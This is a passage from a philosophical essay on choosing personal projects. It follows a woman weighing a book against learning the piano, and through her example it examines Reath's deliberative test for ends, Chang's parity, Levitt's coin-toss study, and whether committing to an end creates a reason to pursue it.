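Rawls and Reath disagree about what a person is supposed to find out through this reflection. When Rawls's principles don't settle a choice, the person has to estimate how much she wants each thing. He calls his definition of the good "purely formal" and accepts that almost anything could satisfy it. His example is an intelligent man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Rawls would first look for some other explanation, perhaps that the man counts grass to avoid people. But if the man can enjoy nothing else and cannot change, Rawls concludes that counting grass is good for him.

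Rawls thinks such people are rare because of what he calls the Aristotelian Principle. Other things being equal, people enjoy using their trained abilities, and they enjoy it more as the activity becomes more complex. Someone who can play both chess and draughts will usually prefer chess. This is a claim about human psychology, not a standard of worth, and Rawls says his definition of the good would hold even if the principle were false. The principle also would not help Mara much, because it predicts that she will move on from nursery tunes to sonatas if she learns the piano, but doesn't settle whether she should have written the book instead.

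Reath expects more of the man who counts grass, who has to ask what kind of person the counting makes him and whether other people can see anything in it. Other people matter to Rawls too, but because he thinks people can't go on believing their efforts are worthwhile unless some of their associates appreciate those efforts. Reath treats other people's judgements as bearing on whether the activity *is* worthwhile. The man might still meet Reath's standard if he saw something in the grass that others had missed, but enjoying the counting would not be enough.

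### Does the procedure find good reasons or make them?

All of this is compatible with the modest claim that the procedure helps people find good reasons and discard bad ones. Reath makes a much stronger claim. He thinks that a consideration is a good reason because it would pass the procedure's test, and that it has exactly as much weight as the procedure would give it. On his view, the procedure makes reasons good, as an election makes someone mayor, rather than detecting what is already the case, as a blood test detects anaemia.

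The strong claim still allows for mistakes, because Reath means the weight that a consideration *would* receive in deliberation that satisfied the constraints. If Mara spends ten minutes on the question after a bad night, she may get the weight wrong, just as officials can miscount votes. The claim also doesn't imply that she makes the piano worthwhile by choosing it, which was the view Regan objected to.

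The difference matters because philosophers on every side can accept the modest claim. An intuitionist can say that careful reflection is the most reliable way to discover which ends have value, and a Humean can say that it shows people what they most steadily want. Only the strong claim gives a third account of where an end's worth comes from.

Reath's main reason for the strong claim is that something must determine how much a reason weighs. If no values exist independently of deliberation, and the strength of a person's desires doesn't determine the weight, the procedure is the obvious candidate. This argument depends on ruling out those two alternatives. An intuitionist, who believes that independent values determine the weight, doesn't need the procedure to do it. Reath admits that a full argument for the claim would be "a tall order".

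### Is pain bad before anyone judges it?

Severe pain is probably the hardest case for the strong claim. Swenson (2006) begins *Pain and Value* with the remark "If anything is intrinsically bad, pain is", and argues that every theory of value, including Kantian ones, must account for pain's apparent badness.

Nagel (1986), in *Pleasure and Pain*, argues that physical pain is objectively bad. People respond to it involuntarily, and their response doesn't depend on a prior desire or a justification. A detached observer has no reasonable ground for overruling the sufferer's judgment, so everyone has a reason to want the pain to stop. According to Hill, however, Nagel holds that it is irrational to ignore another person's pain without a competing reason, but not irrational to ignore her personal projects.

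Hill doubts that pains and projects differ in this way. In a passage Reath quotes, Hill asks whether pains are "inherently reasons for choice rather than reasons by choice" and concludes that they are reasons by choice. He means that reflective people always count severe pain as a reason when they deliberate properly, and that philosophers who call pain bad in itself are saying nothing more than this. He doesn't mean that Mara could decide that her toothache gives her no reason to see a dentist.

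But reflective people presumably always take pain into account because they know what it feels like, and it is hard to see what their deliberation adds to this. A baby with earache has never deliberated about anything, so it would be odd to explain why its pain is bad by describing how adults reason. Hill could reply that pain would not be bad if no creature minded it. That may be true, but it makes the badness of pain depend on how creatures respond to it, not on a procedure for deliberating. On this point, Nagel seems to have the better argument.

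The strong claim could still be true of projects. Nearly everyone who feels severe pain wants it to stop, but many people who hear a piano have no wish to play one. If Nagel is right about pain, Mara would have a reason against the piano if practising hurt her wrists, and that reason wouldn't depend on the procedure, though the worth of playing still could. Reath extends Hill's point about pain to every consideration that supports a final end, but he could give up the claim about pain and keep it for discretionary ends.

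### The intuitionist's objection

Intuitionists won't accept even this narrower version. They can object that Reath has reasoned in a circle:

1. Writing the book is worthwhile if Mara would be reflectively satisfied with having chosen it.
2. She has reason to be satisfied with having chosen it only if writing it is worthwhile.

Reath accepts that reflective satisfaction would look arbitrary if it were not based on the merits of the end. His examples of these merits include making good use of one's human capacities and having features that others admire. An intuitionist will say that these are substantive standards of value, and that the procedure only helps Mara apply them.

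Reath replies that the procedure establishes the standards, and his first stage explains how it could start without any. Mara begins with an attraction that seems to her to be a reason, perhaps a sense that it would be a pity to lose the residents' memories. She has not yet judged that the book is worthwhile. She can then examine whether this still seems a reason in a month, to other people, and when she imagines looking back at seventy. If it does, she can judge that it is a good reason without comparing it with a standard that existed beforehand.

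This is a reasonable answer to the charge of circularity, but it means that Mara's interests supply most of the content. If neither the book nor the piano had attracted her, the procedure would not have recommended either. Reath (2011) notices a similar limit when discussing Herman's work in *Will, Obligatory Ends and the Completion of Practical Reason*, where he says that the principle of acting on sufficient reasons may be able to constrain choice but seems too thin to initiate action by itself. Herman uses facts about human nature to derive obligatory ends from that principle. No such derivation will pick out the book or the piano, so Mara has to rely on what interests her.

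People with different interests may therefore reach different conclusions. Suppose Mara's friend deliberates as carefully as she does and concludes that nobody has any reason to record what old people remember about shops that closed fifty years ago. He means that the project isn't worthwhile, not just that it would bore him. Reath separates reasons for thinking an end worthwhile from reasons for making it one's own. He is inclined to think that any reflective person has reason to appreciate a worthwhile end, even one that wouldn't suit them. On that view, Mara and her friend can't both be right about whether the project is worthwhile.

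An intuitionist can say that either Mara or her friend has failed to see the value of the memories, or has imagined a value that isn't there. Reath has to say that one of them has not deliberated well enough, perhaps by giving too little weight to what the other thinks. But his constraints don't specify how much weight is due. Mara may be right that her friend is missing something, but someone with a worthless project may be equally sure that everyone else is. Reath can hope that people who deliberated long enough would come to agree, but the procedure doesn't ensure it. The strong claim is coherent, but he has not shown that it is true.

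### The satisfied criminal

The philosopher John Skorupski asked Reath whether a criminal could be reflectively satisfied with what his crimes had made of him. Reath doesn't think the procedure rules this out. A safe-breaker might be proud of his cunning, skill, courage and single-mindedness, and may well still be proud of them at seventy. Other people might also recognise these qualities as admirable.

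Reath replies that this is no problem for a Kantian, because an end is not fully good unless it also meets moral criteria. Rawls similarly requires a plan of life to be consistent with justice. Reath's reply is fair for discretionary ends, since these are chosen from among the ends reason permits, and safe-breaking isn't one of them.

It works less well for ends that are petty but not clearly wrong. Suppose Mara instead admired people who hold grudges. Looking back at seventy, she might be proud that she had never let her rival get the better of her. Reath says good reasons will stand up to reflection by people generally, so the approval of friends who also admired grudges would not be enough. But other people might admire her persistence, as they admire the safe-breaker's skill. If so, her spite might pass the test, and Reath could reject it only by showing that acting on it was immoral.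 An intuitionist could simply say that spite was a bad reason to write a book.

### Why care about the procedure?

Reath says that the constraints come from the constitutive aim of assessing ends. Anyone who assesses an end must aim to find out whether it is worth pursuing, and he thinks the constraints follow from this aim once we add that the person persists over time and is responsible to herself. But one can accept this and still ask why anyone should assess their ends at all.

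David Enoch raises this kind of question about constitutivism, the view that norms of reason come from what it is to be an agent. Ferrero's *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009) explains Enoch's objection by comparing agency with chess. The rules of chess determine how a knight moves, but they give nobody a reason to play. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who resembles an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. When the shmagent is told that he isn't really acting, he answers that he is perfectly happy without acting. Enoch concludes that the norms of agency bind people only if they have some other reason to be agents.

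Ferrero replies that agency is unlike chess. People can stop playing chess and consider whether to start again, but they are still agents while they consider it. Every other activity is an exercise of agency, and anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already doing what agents do. People can stop being agents by falling asleep, or even by choice, but they can't argue against agency without exercising it.

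Ferrero's argument helps Reath less than it helps philosophers who start from agency itself, because assessing one's ends is a narrower activity than acting. The man who copies out telephone directories is clearly an agent, since he buys pens and works out where he stopped the night before, but he never asks whether the copying is worth doing. If he did ask, he would be looking for a reason, and he could hardly object to stating it and checking whether it was any good. He still would not have to care what kind of person the copying made him, or how he would judge it at seventy. The argument therefore supports the thinner constraints better than those taken from Hill.

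*Practical Deliberation is Normative* defends the related thesis that people cannot deliberate about what to do without using normative concepts. If this is correct, the man uses such concepts when he wonders whether he ought to copy another page before bed. But he can settle that question without considering whether he ought to spend his evenings copying at all.

Other philosophers deny that the norms need the support Enoch asks for. According to *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if they had no further reason to be agents. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers have overestimated the objection because both sides have mistaken the source of the norm's authority. Reath could similarly say that his constraints bind anyone who assesses an end, whether or not they had a reason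 to start. That would be enough for Mara, who already wants to know whether her book is worth writing, but it would not give us grounds to criticise the man with the directories.

Reath admits that he has not shown that every rational agent must care about the worth of her ends, though he thinks it is natural to suppose so. Hill takes Kant to think that someone who completely lacked this concern would not be fully rational, and he suspects that most people would agree, in some sense of "rational".

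The modest claim survives these objections. Someone who wants to choose well can see the point of each constraint without settling where value comes from. By applying them, Mara avoids a bad reason for writing her book and a version of the piano project that would have trapped her. The strong claim remains unproven, and it is most plausible for projects like hers, whose appeal varies widely from person to person. It would imply that the man with the directories has no good reason to copy them if his reasons would fail the test, but this would not make him irrational. Reath would still have to show that it is irrational never to apply the test.

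## What can reason do when two ends are both worth choosing?

Mara has discarded her spite and turned down the teacher who wanted six hours a day, and she still has two projects she can justify to herself. Reath's constraints don't help her further, because an end can only pass or fail them. The other theories often don't settle the choice either. An intuitionist may find both projects worthwhile, Schmidtz's criteria may not separate them, and Richardson's method favours one only if she knows how much each of her ends matters.

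Ullmann-Margalit (2007) argues in *Difficult Choices* that no choice is difficult in principle under rational choice theory, because if the aim is to maximise some value, the only difficulty is in the calculation. Either one of Mara's projects has more of that value or the two are equal, and if they are equal she can toss a coin.

### A free piano teacher

Suppose a retired musician offers to teach Mara for free. She had expected to pay, so the offer makes the piano project slightly better. If the two projects had been exactly equally good, this should make the piano project the better choice, but Mara is as torn as before. The American philosopher Ruth Chang bases what she calls the small improvement argument on reactions like this. Applied to Mara, the version in *Hard Choices* (Chang 2017) runs as follows.

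1. Neither the book nor the piano is better than the other.
2. The piano with free lessons is better than the piano with paid lessons.
3. The piano with free lessons is not better than the book.
4. If the book and the piano were equally good, anything better than the piano would also be better than the book.
5. So the book and the piano are not equally good.

Every step has to compare the options in the same respect, here how good each would be as a project for Mara's evenings. If the argument is sound, neither project is better than the other, nor are they equally good. This conflicts with the completeness axiom.

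Some experimental evidence suggests that people lack complete rankings. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues offered people real goods. One group had to choose, while the other could put off choosing at a small cost. When people in the second group did choose, their choices were generally more consistent than the first group's. A model with incomplete preferences also explained the second group's behaviour better than standard rational choice did. But someone might put off a choice because she doesn't yet know which option is better, so the experiments don't show why a ranking is missing.

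### Does Mara simply not know which is better?

Perhaps one project is better and Mara can't tell which. She would then be wrong to assert the first and third steps of the argument, since she knows only that neither project *seems* better.

Chang has two replies. First, people can be torn even about matters on which they are the authority. Someone who tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie may find that neither tastes better to her. She adds whipped cream to the pie, which improves it, and still finds it no better than the sorbet. She has all the information she needs, because the only issue is how they taste to her now.

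The other reply is that people don't need knowledge to decide what to do. A person on her way to work may decide not to go back because she is sure enough that she switched off the kitchen lights, although she could be mistaken. Chang thinks people can likewise be sure enough that two options aren't equal and that neither is better, though people need more confidence when more is at stake.

The dessert example is convincing, but Mara can't sample two years of writing before she chooses. Chang extrapolates from desserts to careers, and the longer a project lasts, the more there is that someone choosing it may not know. Mara may discover that she hates interviewing people or that her hands are too stiff for scales.

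Still, ignorance alone doesn't explain why the free lessons leave Mara torn. If two sealed envelopes contain unknown sums, and there is no reason to think either holds more, clipping a pound coin to one makes it the better bet, even though nobody has learned what is inside. If Mara were uncertain about her two projects in the same way, she should take the free lessons. Since she doesn't see why she should, she probably lacks a settled view of how much each project's merits count, as well as facts about how each would go.

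The ignorance explanation has practical consequences. If Mara might be missing facts, she could draft a chapter and take a month of lessons before she decides. If she has all the facts and is still torn, more investigation would waste her time.

### Incomparability and vagueness

Another explanation is that the book and the piano cannot be compared at all. Chang distinguishes this from the lack of a common unit of value. Nobody can say how many slices of apple pie a lifetime's achievement is worth, but the achievement is obviously better. Two options are incomparable only if neither is better, they are not equal, and no other comparative relation holds between them.

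Joseph Raz, a legal and moral philosopher, thinks that this is common and that people can still choose rationally. On his view, reasons make options eligible, and the will chooses among the eligible ones. Mara's reasons make both the book and the piano eligible, so whichever she chooses, she can explain what is good about it and doesn't need to show that it is better than the other.

Chang objects to the way Raz explains such choices. Raz imagines someone choosing between a pear and a banana that are incomparable. He holds that her wanting the pear is not a reason that helps determine which is better, but that it can make choosing the pear rational. Chang thinks this fails either way. If wanting the pear bears on which fruit to choose, the chooser should have counted it from the start, and the pear was better all along. If it doesn't, bringing it in replaces the original choice with a different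 one.

Chang's broader objection is that nothing could guide a choice between incomparable options. If two options are equally good, she argues, a person can conclude that they are equal and is then rationally permitted to take either. But reasoning about incomparable options reaches no conclusion, so the person can only "plump" for one, as in Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who must decide whether to join the Free French or stay with his mother. Sartre thought that no reasons or values guided the young man before he chose. But people choose careers and spouses as rational agents, so Chang infers that these options are comparable.

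This seems too strict. Chang notes that Raz may need only the principle that a choice is rational if there is a reason for it and no overriding reason against it. Mara meets this condition if she writes the book to preserve her neighbours' memories. Her reason doesn't defeat her reasons for playing the piano, but she still acts on it, and it is hard to see why her choice should fall outside reason. For discretionary ends, Raz's principle seems right.

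The British philosopher John Broome suggested in 1997 that cases like Mara's involve vagueness instead. Suppose the musician adds a piano to the free lessons, then a soundproof room, then a place in a good amateur trio. Eventually the piano project becomes clearly better than the book, but there need be no exact point at which this happens, just as no single lost hair makes a man bald. For some of the offers along the way, it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that the piano is better. The free lessons improve the piano project but leave it in this range, so the third step of Chang's argument is not definitely true.

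Chang replies that vagueness would make such choices easy. She thinks that if it is indeterminate which option is better, a person can reasonably settle the matter any way she likes, so vagueness doesn't capture what is hard about choosing a career. But a choice can also be painful because the person must give up something she would have valued for years. Mara would feel that loss even if "better" were only vague. Chang acknowledges that other philosophers find vagueness more promising than she does, and her brief reply gives them little reason to change their minds.

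### Parity

Chang's own explanation is that the book and the piano are on a par. Parity is a fourth way two things can compare, alongside better, worse and equal. She defines it in terms of the difference in value between two options. That difference may favour one option or neither, and it may be zero or more than zero.

- If one option is better, the difference favours it and is greater than zero.
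- If the options are equally good, the difference favours neither and is zero.
- If the options are on a par, the difference favours neither but is still greater than zero.

Chang thinks that two options can differ in value by some amount without either being better, though weights and lengths never differ that way, because values have qualities as well as quantities. Options are typically on a par when they are very different in kind but close in value. A teacher might give a B both to an original but muddled essay and to a solid but unoriginal one. Neither essay is better, but it would be strange to say that the difference in their value is zero.

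Unlike equality, parity is not transitive. The piano with free lessons is on a par with the book, and the book is on a par with the piano with paid lessons, but the piano with free lessons is better than the piano with paid ones. It also follows that a project can be better than another in one respect, and no worse in any other, without being better overall. Mara may find the two projects on a par in every respect except cost, where the piano is cheaper, and still not have to choose the piano.

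Chang argues that very different things can be compared, since a thimbleful of sorbet gives less pleasure than a large slice of pie. In the same way, a good book is better than learning one nursery tune. But a believer in incomparability can accept these extreme cases and still insist that nothing in between can be compared. It is not obvious how examples could decide between the two views, because both predict that Mara will remain torn when the musician offers free lessons.

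Their practical advice is also similar, since on both views Mara may take up either project. Chang adds that Mara can rationally commit to one, which creates a new reason for it, or drift into one.

### Picking and choosing

In a 1977 paper, Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing, which is deciding for reasons, from picking. People pick when they want one of several things and are strictly indifferent about which. In one of Ullmann-Margalit's examples, a shopper faces a row of identical soup cans. The shopper has a reason to take a can but no reason to take any particular can, and would be foolish to stand there looking for such a reason.

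The small improvement test distinguishes Mara's choice from the shopper's. The shopper would take whichever can was a penny cheaper, but the free lessons don't settle the matter for Mara. She also gives up something different depending on what she decides, whereas the shopper loses nothing by leaving the other cans on the shelf. Schmidtz's advice to pick one option and get on with it therefore suits the choice between cans of soup better than the choice between the book and the piano.

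Mara may still end up doing something like picking. Her reasons for writing the book explain why she is writing it rather than copying out telephone directories, but not why she is writing it rather than playing the piano. Ullmann-Margalit suggests that picking may underlie, "at the core of our being, what we are". If so, reasons may not settle even the decisions that shape people most. Mara has nevertheless narrowed countless possible projects down to two that she can justify, so her decision needn't be arbitrary in every sense.

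### Losing by permissible steps

If Mara may choose either project, she may presumably also change her mind, though she can lose something by doing so. Suppose it is spring and the town archive has offered to transcribe her interviews if she writes the book.

1. In March she plans to write the book with the archive's help.
2. In April she switches to the piano, which is neither better nor worse. The archive promises its help to somebody else.
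3. In May, before her first lesson, she switches back to the book, which she must now write without help. This version of the book is neither better nor worse than the piano.

At each switch she took an option no worse than the one she gave up. Yet she has ended up with a worse project than the one she had in March, which she could have kept by doing nothing.

This resembles a money pump, which decision theorists use to test whether a pattern of preferences is rational. According to *Money-Pump Arguments*, such an argument shows that someone who breaks a supposed rule of rationality would end up paying for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance which decisions she would face. A person with circular preferences can lose this way because she *prefers* every swap, whereas Mara is only permitted to make hers. So the sequence shows a risk of having no ranking,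 but it doesn't prove that having none is irrational.

One way to avoid the loss is to keep what one has unless something better comes along. Economists call this status quo maintenance and have found that people often do it. In *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, Mandler (2004) explains that behavioural economists usually account for it by supposing that a person's preferences change with what she owns. Each new possession then in effect turns her into a different agent, so we cannot judge whether her decisions make her better or worse off. Mandler proposes that her preferences may instead stay the same but be incomplete.

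On this account, Mara keeps whichever project she already has, the book or the piano, and switches only to something better, so no series of switches can leave her worse off. Her choices may still look inconsistent to an observer. If her project were the book without the archive's help, she would refuse to switch to the piano. If her project were the piano, she would refuse to switch to the book even with the archive's help. But she would happily exchange the book without help for the book with it. If each refusal showed a preference, her preferences would go in a circle. Mandler (2005) defends choices of this kind as rational in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield also regards keeping the status quo as a reasonable rule of thumb when options are incommensurate in value.

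The rule has a drawback for discretionary ends. People often fall into their first projects by accident, and the rule would stop them from switching to any alternative that was only equally worthwhile. A less restrictive rule would forbid people from accepting an option worse than one they had already given up. Mara could then move from the book to the piano in April, but she could move back in May only if the archive's offer still stood.

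Both rules let past choices constrain later ones, and it is not obvious why they should. By May the archive's help is gone whatever Mara does, and she has to choose between the piano and the unaided book, neither of which is better. If she refuses the book because of help she can no longer get, she resembles someone who sits through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. The rule makes more sense to adopt in March, when she still has the archive's help to lose and can foresee that she might waver. But it will protect her only if she still follows it in May, when her options alone give her no reason to.

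### Letting a coin decide

Status quo maintenance also assumes that people lose little by staying where they are. In *Heads or Tails*, the economist Steven Levitt (2020) tested this with people who were stuck on a major decision. If they were on the margin between two options, their choice should make no difference on average. In January 2013, he set up a website where people could toss a virtual coin to decide. He recruited them mainly through his Freakonomics podcast and blog, along with Reddit and the press. Over about a year they made 22,511 usable tosses, including 2,186 about quitting a job, 1,686 about ending a relationship and 415 about having a child.

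Before the toss, participants rated their happiness and estimated how likely they were to make the change. The website then generated heads or tails at random, with heads usually meaning change. Levitt asked them to follow the result for the next two months, and surveyed them after two months and again after six. About 30 per cent of participants also named a friend or relative he could ask.

After two months, 63 per cent of respondents had followed the result of the coin toss, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. For important decisions the figure was 56 per cent, and people who got heads were about 11 percentage points more likely to have made the change than people who got tails.

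Levitt compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, because people who changed differed from people who didn't in other ways, such as age and income. He then divided the difference in the two groups' average happiness by the difference in the share who had changed. For important decisions, he estimated that changing raised happiness after six months by 2.15 points on a ten-point scale among people whose decision the coin had swayed. The standard error was 0.65, so the plausible range is about 0.9 to 3.4 points. After two months, the estimate was 0.55 and not statistically significant. For less important decisions, he found no clear effect on happiness at either time.

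People who got heads were only about a quarter of a point happier than people who got tails (2.15 multiplied by the 11-percentage-point difference in behaviour). The estimate of 2.15 comes from attributing this whole gap to the roughly one person in nine whose decision the coin changed, so it depends heavily on the assumption that the coin affected happiness only by changing what people did. If getting heads itself made people a tenth of a point happier, perhaps because they felt encouraged, that would add almost a full point to the estimate.

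Participants also selected themselves. They tended to be young, male and well educated, they already liked Levitt's work, and they were willing to consult a coin about serious decisions, including decisions about their marriages. Many never answered the later surveys, though Levitt found no sign that happy people who had got heads were especially likely to reply. Friends and relatives mostly confirmed what participants reported, but they too were judging how happy someone seemed. Six months is also a short time to assess a new career.

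Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about major changes. This is some evidence for the ignorance explanation, since many people who felt torn seem to have had an option that would have made them happier. It is weaker evidence about taking up new ends. Among the important decisions, the effect after six months was statistically significant only for quitting a job and breaking up, which both mean giving something up. The estimates for having a child, going back to school and starting a business were too imprecise to draw conclusions from. A person may also have good reasons for a choice that doesn't make her happier.

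Levitt left out choices between two new options, such as which college to attend, so his results don't cover Mara's choice between the book and the piano. But her status quo is an empty evening, and if his finding extends to people like her, she is more likely to make a mistake by starting neither project than by starting the wrong one.

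## Does committing to an end create a new reason to pursue it?

Suppose Mara decides to write the book. She sets aside Tuesday and Thursday evenings for it and tells nobody. The residents' memories are no more worth recording than they were the day before, and the piano appeals to her as much as it did. Yet if she watches television next Tuesday, she will have failed to do something she set out to do, which would not have been true before she decided.

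Reath thinks a new reason explains the difference. By committing to the book, Mara gives herself a "reason of commitment" to pursue it, in addition to the reasons that made it worth choosing.

### Legislation and promising

A normative power is the ability to create a reason or a requirement by an act of will. Many acts produce reasons without any such power. Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, gives the example of punching someone in the nose. The puncher acquires a reason to make amends, much as a walker acquires a reason to swerve when a boulder falls onto the path, but neither creates the reason by willing it.

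The standard examples of normative powers are legislation and promising. Reath imagines a legislature that makes yearly car inspections compulsory. Drivers already had good reasons to have their cars inspected, such as protecting themselves and others. The law creates a further reason.

Following Raz, Reath notes two marks of such reasons. First, they are independent of content. The law gives a driver a reason to have her car inspected whatever the merits of inspections, and if the legislature had chosen a different interval, she would have had a reason to comply with that instead. Second, they exclude some opposing reasons from consideration rather than outweighing them. Before the law, a driver could weigh the cost of an inspection against its benefits. Now she can't cite the cost as a reason for skipping it, or even the fact that she has found a better way to keep the roads safe.

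Promises also have both marks. If Mara had promised an editor an essay, she would have a reason to write it apart from anything she might learn from it. She could not excuse herself by saying that the topic was duller than she expected or that she would now rather write about something else.

Legislation and promising depend on social practices, but Mara can commit herself to a book without one. Reath suggests that her power to do so depends instead on norms that are part of the structure of rational agency.

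### Mara's bored week

Five weeks later, Mara is bored with transcribing a long interview about bus routes. On Tuesday evening she is tired, there is a good film on television, and she can hear her neighbour practising the piano. On Reath's account, none of this is a legitimate reason to leave the book alone that evening, because a reason of commitment excludes a present lack of interest, the effort the end requires, distraction and the pull of other interests. This holds even if Mara chose the book largely because she expected to enjoy writing it.

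Other reasons still count. If her daughter falls ill on Thursday, Mara can put the book aside, because her daughter matters more to her. Reath says that people who set an end also give it a place among their other ends, and that the new reason is only a reason to pursue it in the way that place calls for. Mara gave the book two evenings a week, so she does nothing wrong by going for a walk on Sunday.

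She can also reconsider the whole project. If she is still bored in the summer, or comes to think the book would be less valuable than she thought, she may have good reason to give it up. Once she gives it up, her reason of commitment lapses. Boredom can therefore be a reason to abandon the book, but not to neglect it while it remains her end. Similarly, a bored employee may resign, but until he does, he can't stay at home because his job is boring.

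But unlike the employee, Mara can quit without notice or anyone's consent. She could give up the book at seven on Tuesday, watch the film, and adopt the book again on Wednesday morning. Reath could reply that someone who expects to resume on Wednesday hasn't given anything up. That seems right about one evening, but it doesn't address someone who sincerely abandons every project after a month. He never violates a reason of commitment, because he withdraws each commitment before acting against it.

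### What commitment does for an agent

Reath appeals to Korsgaard's idea of self-constitution to argue that people have this power. Korsgaard argues that the principles of practical reason are standards internal to willing. In her view, a person who follows them creates a self over and above her various motives, and makes this self as a whole the cause of her actions.

Suppose Mara could not commit herself to anything. At seven o'clock her wish to see the film would be strongest, so she would turn on the television. At eight she would hear the neighbour and look up the price of pianos, and at nine she would feel guilty and open her notes. She would act on each motive in turn, but it would be hard to say that she had directed her evening. According to Reath, when Mara commits herself to the book, she gives herself a reason that deprives conflicting motives of rational weight. She becomes what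 he calls a centre of normative guidance, rather than just the place where her motives compete.

This explains well why people need to be able to commit themselves, since few would finish a two-year project if they had to weigh it against the alternatives again every evening. It is less clear that a commitment must give them a *reason* to pursue the end, because a rule against inconsistency might give Mara's evenings the same unity. Unity also doesn't show that an end deserves any support, since the man who has spent ten years trying to ruin a former friend directs his evenings more firmly than Mara does.

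In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) raises a version of Enoch's challenge against Korsgaard. Chang doubts that Korsgaard can explain why people should conform to the norms of agency without appealing to reasons that don't come from the will.

### Can deciding on a foolish end make it reasonable?

The best-known objection to the idea that decisions create reasons comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Philosophers call it the bootstrapping objection, because if decisions created reasons, a person could make an action reasonable merely by deciding on it. Suppose that Mara's brother is thinking of collecting every bus ticket his city issued in 1987.

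1. On Monday he has a weak reason to collect the tickets, since he is mildly curious about them. He has a somewhat stronger reason not to, since it would use up his savings.
2. On Tuesday he decides to collect them anyway.
3. If deciding on an end gives a person a reason to pursue it, then on Wednesday he has a reason that he lacked on Monday.
4. If the new reason is strong enough, it tips the balance, and he now ought to spend his savings on bus tickets.
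5. But nothing has changed about the tickets or the savings. He has only made a foolish decision.

One could avoid the fourth step by making the new reason too weak to tip the balance, but the third step would still be hard to accept. Chang, who endorses Bratman's objection, imagines someone who intends to cut off his own thumb at noon. His intention doesn't seem to give him even a weak reason to do it.

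Reath could say that foolish decisions don't create reasons of commitment, because these arise only when someone has judged after proper scrutiny that the end is worth adopting. But the brother could scrutinise his end carefully and still get it wrong. Either his mistaken judgement gives him a reason to collect the tickets, which brings the objection back, or it gives him none, and he is free to neglect an end he sincerely holds.

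Raz supplied the two marks that Reath uses, but in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* (2005) he sides with those who deny that our ends are reasons to take the means to them. He says that a would-be murderer can't create a reason to poison his victim just by adopting the goal of killing him.

In Raz's view, reasons to take means come from the value of what they lead to. If something is worth doing, and no other reason defeats the reason to do it, then people have reason to follow one of the plans that would make it possible, whether or not it is one of their ends. His example is Annabel, who has a two-year-old child but cares only about her career. Feeding the child is not one of her ends, but she plainly has reason to buy food for the child. By the same argument, even before Mara decided to write the book, she had reason to find residents to interview, because the book was worth writing,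 and she had as much reason to find a piano teacher.

Acting on a decision, however, can create a new reason, because it can change the facts. Raz imagines someone who has equally good reason to see either of two films and intends to see one of them. If he buys a ticket for it, he has a better reason to see that one, but if he buys a ticket for the other film, he has reason to change his mind. Likewise, once Mara has recorded twenty interviews, she has a better reason to write the book than she had at the start. The interviews give her this better reason, and would do so even if she had recorded them merely to pass the time.

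Yet Raz also acknowledges that a person who fails to take the means to his ends seems irrational in a distinctive way, whether or not those ends are good. A man who intends to poison someone but never gets round to buying the poison has failed by his own standards, even though it is good that he failed. Anyone who denies that ends are reasons must explain this failure in some other way.

### A requirement in place of a reason

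Broome agrees that intentions are not reasons, but holds that they place people under requirements of rationality. On his view, these requirements apply to combinations of attitudes. For example, it is irrational to intend an end without intending what one believes to be a necessary means, but this requirement doesn't provide a reason to intend either the end or the means.

Philosophers state this requirement in two ways. Let E be Mara's intention to write the book, B her belief that she can't write it without interviewing the residents, and M her intention to interview them.

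- Narrow scope: if E and B, then rationality requires M.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that (if E and B, then M).

On the narrow-scope version, if Mara intends to write the book and believes that she needs the interviews, rationality requires her to intend to do them. On Broome's wide-scope version, the requirement covers the whole conditional, so she can satisfy it either by intending to do the interviews or by giving up the book.

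The narrow version implies that as long as Mara's brother intends to collect the tickets and believes that he must spend his savings to do so, rationality requires him to intend to spend them. This is uncomfortably close to bootstrapping. Defenders of the narrow version can reply that people sometimes have no reason to do what rationality requires of them. The wide version doesn't need this reply, because it implies only that he must not go on intending to collect the tickets while refusing to pay for them. The sensible way to comply is to stop collecting.

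But the wide version may be too permissive. Mara could also satisfy it by persuading herself, against the evidence, that she can write the book without speaking to anyone. B would then be false, so she would no longer have the forbidden combination. Nobody would regard this as a rational way out. Broome's defenders can say that a separate requirement, to believe what the evidence supports, rules it out. The narrow version also captures the thought that, as long as she has the end, what is missing is the means.

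For discretionary ends, the wide version seems better. Suppose Mara complains to a friend every week about her book but never works on it. Eventually the friend will tell her to get on with it or give it up. He objects to her keeping the goal without acting on it, and he can do so even if he thinks writing the book would be a waste of time.

### Is Reath's reason more than Broome's requirement?

In a note, Reath admits that he wavers between calling the product of commitment an additional reason and calling it a normative requirement. He describes reasons of commitment as close to Broome's requirements, or perhaps a kind of them. But he is clear that they are not *pro tanto* reasons, which count in favour of something and can be outweighed. He thinks the bootstrapping objection doesn't apply to them because they add nothing to the merits of an end.

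This is a good answer to the objection, because if the brother's decision adds no weight to his reasons, it can't change which option they favor. But it makes "additional reason" a misleading name. People who hear that Mara has an additional reason to write her book will naturally think the case for writing it is now stronger.

Reath's description of Mara's situation is closer to the narrow version than to Broome's own wide version. On Reath's account, she is required to pursue the book until she withdraws her commitment, so giving it up ends the requirement. On the wide version, giving it up satisfies the requirement. She does nothing wrong by giving it up on either view, so the practical difference is small.

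Broome's requirement and Reath's reason seem to differ more on the bored Tuesday. Broome's requirement covers only means that a person believes to be necessary, and no single evening is necessary for finishing a book, since Mara could always write on Wednesday instead. She could reason this way every evening for two years without violating the requirement, until she saw that there was no time left. Reath's reason applies before then, because it is a reason to keep the book in the place she has given it among her ends.

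However, she gave it that place by deciding to write on Tuesdays and Thursdays, and that decision is an intention. If she still intends to write this evening and believes that she can't do so without turning off the television, Broome's requirement applies. The requirement also has both of Raz's marks. It is independent of content, since it holds for intentions about bus tickets as much as for intentions about books. And boredom can't justify keeping the intention and the belief without intending to turn off the television, though it may be a reason to drop the intention to write. If Mara formed no intention about particular evenings, it is hard to see what she does wrong by taking this one off.

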